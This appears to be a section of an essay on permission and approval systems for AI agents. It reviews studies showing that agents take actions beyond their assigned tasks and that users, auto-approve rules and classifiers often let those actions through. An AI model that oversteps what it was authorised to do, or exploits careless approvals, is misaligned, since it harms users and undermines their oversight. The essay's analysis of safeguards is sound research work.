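These figures give a rough idea of how informative an approval is as a label. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and users approve 97% of the safe ones. If they approve dangerous commands as often as the testers did, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.89%. A refusal raises it to about 4.4%, so refusals are much more informative, though most refused commands would still be safe.

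Repeated approvals are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A rule might let a call run automatically after ten approvals in a row. If each decision were independent and people approved dangerous calls at the testers' average rate, a dangerous call would pass this test 23% of the time. At the testers' rate after 50 prompts, it would pass 60% of the time. Real decisions are probably less independent, because a person who misses a danger once is likely to miss it again.

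Users also grant lasting permissions to stop the interruptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever the script contains.

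An automatic reviewer can misread the record in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action, as consent.

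### When users write the rules

Users could instead decide in advance what an agent may do, when no prompt is interrupting them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

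One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
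| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second group did not.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then they often said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. All the private-information actions that day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without any loss. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for those actions.

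The higher approval rate is hard to interpret because it covers only people who had chosen "ask". Those who felt strongly enough to choose "never" didn't see the prompts. The simulated day also had no real consequences.

Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the user approves it. But a user who understands an action and approves it has authorised it. In the group that wrote rules, all 31 participants who were prompted about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many may have wanted the call.

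Approvals are an ambiguous source for learning rules. Participants in the same group approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have approved without thinking it through. If a system turned this group's majority choices into automatic rules, the agent could read bank transactions without asking, because 15 of the 23 people in the group who saw that prompt approved it.

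### Turning one choice into a narrower rule

Part of the problem is that "always allow" usually covers a whole tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, a program that limits each permission to certain kinds of call. It describes every call by four properties:

$$\varphi = \langle \text{source},\ \text{destination},\ \text{sensitivity},\ \text{effects} \rangle$$

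The effects include reading, writing and deleting. A new call can run automatically if all four properties fall within limits the user has already approved. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers a few rules, some broader than others, such as access to a single file, its folder or a larger part of the project. The user's choice then covers later calls of the same kind. Users can also write prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

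In the report task, the user might let the agent send files from the reports folder to this client. Opening the data folder to everyone would fall outside that rule and trigger a prompt. However, the agent could still attach last year's report without a prompt if it is in the same folder. Such consent rules can therefore limit overreach but don't prevent ordinary mistakes.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and a standing permission for the whole tool stopped none. The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers labelled the sessions using its own definition of a boundary, while auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. Users might also have happily approved some of the 291 calls if asked.

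In a 16-person study, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. The higher rate is less worrying than it would be with broad permissions, because a call outside the chosen limits still triggered a prompt. The benefit depends on people choosing sensible limits, but 13 of the 16 said they normally used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

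Yan suggests a similar approach based on repeated choices. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the system could propose an "allow" rule for that recipient while still asking about others. The user would have to confirm the rule, which would give them a chance to notice if the earlier approvals were careless.

### Predicting what a user would allow

A model can also predict a user's answer without writing a rule. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed about 200 people on whether an assistant should share various kinds of data with different tools. They built a predictor that combines a person's earlier answers with those of people who answered similarly.

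| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All requests, full history | 85.1% |
| The 25.9% of requests with the most confident predictions | 94.4% |
| No history for this person | 66.9% |
| History from one to four earlier tasks | 77.7% |

People allowed 69.3% of the requests in the data, so always predicting "yes" would have been slightly more accurate than the predictor was without any history. With full history, the predictor would still have granted 15.2% of the requests that the person wanted to deny.

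Using only the most confident predictions is safer, but out of 1,000 requests, the system would decide only 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user. The test also left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

Even a perfect predictor of users' permission decisions would reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Predicting what a user would allow therefore can't show whether the task needed the access.

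### Learning rules from feedback on each call

Some systems change permission rules using feedback more specific than a conversation grade. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with feedback on whether each action should have been allowed. A language model proposes rules, such as refusing to send confidential data outside the company, and a program rejects any set of rules that would give contradictory answers. A new rule affects real decisions only after enough evidence supports it, and it stops affecting them if later feedback contradicts it.

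*ActGov* (2026) uses records both to loosen rules and to add new ones. Harmless tasks that the rules blocked reveal rules that are too strict, and successful attacks reveal missing ones. An administrator must confirm the changes.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using whole conversations. After each task, the system uses the trajectory and feedback on it to revise its permission rules, written advice and memory. Over 1,024 simulated tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4% with fixed rules and advice to 18.0% with the revisions, and task success rose from 43.8% to 75.2%.

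These results don't show that an ordinary user's grade would be enough. The feedback covered safety as well as task success, and the changes to the advice and memory may explain much of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge individual actions, using feedback on each action because the result of a whole task is too coarse. With this model added, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.0%.

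### Which changes a grade can justify

Conversation grades are enough for a developer to decide which runs to investigate. If runs with a certain tool start to get worse grades, the developer can reasonably read more of those runs or have a human check a larger sample of the tool's calls. If the drop is large and the possible harm is serious, it also makes sense to require user approval for those calls temporarily. The requirement should have an end date, since the added approval prompts will take some of users' attention away from other prompts.

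Larger changes need evidence about the call itself:

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Review more of a tool's calls | A rise in bad grades |
| Require approval temporarily | A large rise in bad grades, if a failure could be serious |
| Require approval permanently | Calls that a reviewer found to be unauthorised or harmful |
| Let a call run automatically | Enough checked uses of the same kind of call, and permission from the person whose data or account is at risk |
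| Forbid a call | A clear prohibition, or a confirmed harm serious enough that approval is too weak a safeguard |

Letting a call run automatically should require the most care, because nobody is prompted before it happens. Good grades can't show that the agent stayed within its authority, and approvals can't either if people approved prompts without reading them. A developer could check a random sample of calls against what each user had asked for, then use the 3/n bound on that sample. Even a very low failure rate doesn't give the agent authority to open somebody's folder, so the folder's owner still has to agree to the rule that allows it.
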